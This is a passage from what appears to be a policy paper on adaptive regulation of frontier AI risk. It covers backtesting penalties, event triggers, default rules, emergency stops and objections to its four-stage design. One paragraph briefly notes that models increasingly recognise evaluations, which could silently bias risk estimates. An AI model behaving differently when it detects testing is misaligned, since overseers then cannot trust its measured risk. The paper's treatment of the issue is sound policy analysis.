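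Estimates of AI risk can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so the penalty would have to be larger than Basel's, which raises the multiplier by a third at most. Suppose the threefold developer misses eight forecasts, and doubling all its upper bounds would have reduced the misses to the expected number. The regulator would double $F$ from 3 to 6. The upper bound on a blackout would rise from 6 to 12 in 100,000, and the developer would fail. In the red zone, it would also have to replace its own risk model with a cautious one from the panel.

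A developer would then risk missing its forecasts if it stated narrow ranges and exceeding the limit if it stated wide ones, so its safest course would be to report its real uncertainty.

Backtesting can expose a bad forecaster, but it cannot prove that a good record extends to catastrophes. A developer may forecast common events well and still be wrong about a rare one, because the two may have different causes. The forecasts may also fail together, for instance when one new trick defeats several safeguards. The Basel Committee recognised that a sudden change in markets could produce many exceptions from a single cause, and it let supervisors make allowances in extraordinary cases. Its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, in effect since 2022, still includes a revised form of backtesting.

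### Events and the calendar

EPA reviews air pollution limits every eight years and drinking water limits every six. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows at the slower of AISI's two estimated rates, it would double twelve times in eight years, a roughly 4,000-fold increase. Reviews of AI obligations on that timetable would therefore cover obsolete technology.

Most participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that new evidence should prompt updates to a risk model, rather than the calendar alone. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) makes a similar proposal for assessments inside companies, with triggers such as a demonstrated capability, a new high-stakes use or a pattern of incidents. For the grid, any of these events could start a new assessment:

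- A model beats the previous best score on the standard test by a set margin.
- Developers report three near misses of the same kind within 90 days.
- Someone documents a new method of attack.
- New data move an important assumption in the risk model by more than a factor of three.

To use the last trigger, the panel would need a public list of the model's main assumptions, with the evidence for each. A similar trigger would have reopened EPA's risk review of ethylene oxide.

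The panel would decide whether an event had occurred, because a developer that judges its own triggers can argue about them for months, as Anthropic and METR's dispute over research speed showed. A yearly review would remain as a backstop, since slow changes may never set off a trigger.

### Late regulators and sudden dangers

In the older regimes, deadlines worked better when missing one had a consequence. Carlson and Burtraw found that agencies with wide discretion and no deadlines may not act. Lawsuits over missed deadlines are slow, so the design relies mainly on defaults.

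| What is late | What happens automatically |
|---|---|
| The regulator's decision, six months after the panel finds an area ready for the next stage | The panel's draft standard takes effect |
| The yearly update of the best-performer floor | The latest best result, with its allowance for luck, becomes the floor |
| A developer's test results | The developer cannot release the model or widen its internal use |
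| The panel's yearly finding | Existing duties continue, and anyone affected can sue |

American courts might object to a panel's draft becoming law without the regulator's approval. Congress could avoid this by writing default numbers into the statute, as it did for coke ovens. Those numbers would become outdated quickly, but even a crude default gives the developers and the regulator a reason to finish something better.

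The stages would be too slow for a danger that appears suddenly, so the regulator also needs an emergency power to stop a release or an internal use. *Who Can Say No?* suggests that the law should specify what evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts, that only an independent body should be able to extend it, and that the developer should have a fast right of appeal. Under this obligation, the regulator could order a 14-day stop if it had evidence of a significant risk of catastrophe, even if the catastrophe was not imminent. The panel could extend the stop if the evidence held up.

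The paper would also require supervisors to publish their reasons for every override and to record their decisions not to act for later review. Otherwise, an official who never uses an emergency power would leave no record of the warnings that came in.

### Conditions for loosening

New evidence should be able to loosen the obligation as well as tighten it. The air quality reviews relaxed some standards for good reasons, and the Delaney Clause shows what can go wrong when evidence can only tighten a rule. But loosening should be harder than tightening, because companies that would save money under looser rules have a strong interest in pressing for them.

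Under the design, the regulator could use the best available evidence to tighten a requirement. To loosen one, it would first need a public finding from the panel that the upper bound on the risk would remain acceptable. If later data undermined that finding, the old requirement would return without a new cost-benefit case, as the NRC once proposed for relaxed rules on pipe breaks. These protections would apply from the day the regulator adopted a standard, to avoid a dispute like the one over PFAS.

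The panel could replace a test at any time. It would run the old and new tests on the same models and set the new pass mark to be at least as strict as the old one. If the old test turned out to predict nothing, it would offer no protection to preserve. The panel would have to say so publicly, and the area would return to stage 2 with its prescribed safeguards still in place.

The floor would also stay fixed when competitors became more dangerous, so standards would not gradually weaken, as they can when developers measure their risk against their rivals'.

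### Objections

Until an area reaches stage 4, evidence can bring stricter duties, so a developer may prefer not to produce any. Outside testing weakens this incentive but does not remove it, because much of the best evidence comes from inside the company. A law could presume the worst plausible value wherever a developer withholds data, much as American pesticide law adds a tenfold safety margin when data on children are missing. It could also charge developers fees to fund measurement research, with higher fees for areas still at an early stage.

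Reporting also needs some protection. Participants in the workshop suggested safe harbours for developers that disclose a danger before they have a fix. They pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines hesitated to share such data directly with their regulator. Protection should cover the act of reporting but not the harm itself, because otherwise victims would bear the losses so that the regulator could get information.

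Developers may also focus on measurable risks and neglect the rest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that thresholds necessarily centre on what people can measure, even when they cannot fully measure the underlying risk. If hacking reached stage 3 while loss of control remained at stage 1, a developer would naturally move staff to work on hacking risks. The review of safety frameworks found that most developers already score near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

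American rules for cleaner petrol had a similar problem. They let refiners choose which smog-forming compounds to remove, and many removed the least reactive ones, so ozone fell less than it could have. Keeping each risk on its own schedule would help a little, as would reserving a fixed share of the testing budget for the least measured risks. Neither would fully solve the problem, which is probably the design's most serious weakness because the risks that are hardest to measure may be the worst.

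A developer could skew estimates that come from expert judgement by choosing optimistic experts or phrasing the questions to suit itself. Using language models to simulate experts is cheaper, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it is circular, because the models making the estimates resemble the systems being assessed. As models get better at recognising evaluations, their estimates may also become biased without anyone noticing.

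The panel should therefore choose the experts and publish the questions in advance, and several teams should build separate risk models. Combining the teams' full ranges before calculating the upper bound is better than picking one team's bound, because disagreement widens the combined range and counts against the developer until someone resolves it. If three teams put the upper bound at 4, 7 and 15 in 100,000, a developer that could choose would take the 4 and pass. Taking the highest would let one pessimistic team block every release, and taking the middle one would ignore the disagreement.

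A four-stage law could lag behind the technology at every stage, so the statute should contain only the stages, the limit, the defaults and the procedure. The panel would keep the tests in a technical manual that it could revise within weeks. The statute would have to explicitly grant and limit that power, or companies could challenge each revision in court. Even so, the evidence for stage 4 would take at least two years to collect, and several generations of models would appear in the meantime. Until then, the emergency power and the best-performer floor would have to provide most of the protection.

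Finally, a country's rules may not bind its rivals abroad. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, warns that overly strict national rules could deny people the benefits of AI without much reducing global risk. A country with a large market can apply its rules to every model sold there, as the United States did with imported cars, but it cannot stop an attacker from downloading a foreign open model, which may be only months behind the best closed ones.

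The objection is much weaker against the early stages. Incident reports and outside tests burden a developer little compared with a delayed release, and they give governments information about dangers that foreign models will soon pose too. A binding risk limit could be a far greater burden, and its benefit might last only until an open model caught up. For attacks on the grid, the months gained would help mainly if power companies used them to find and fix the flaws that the next open model could exploit.
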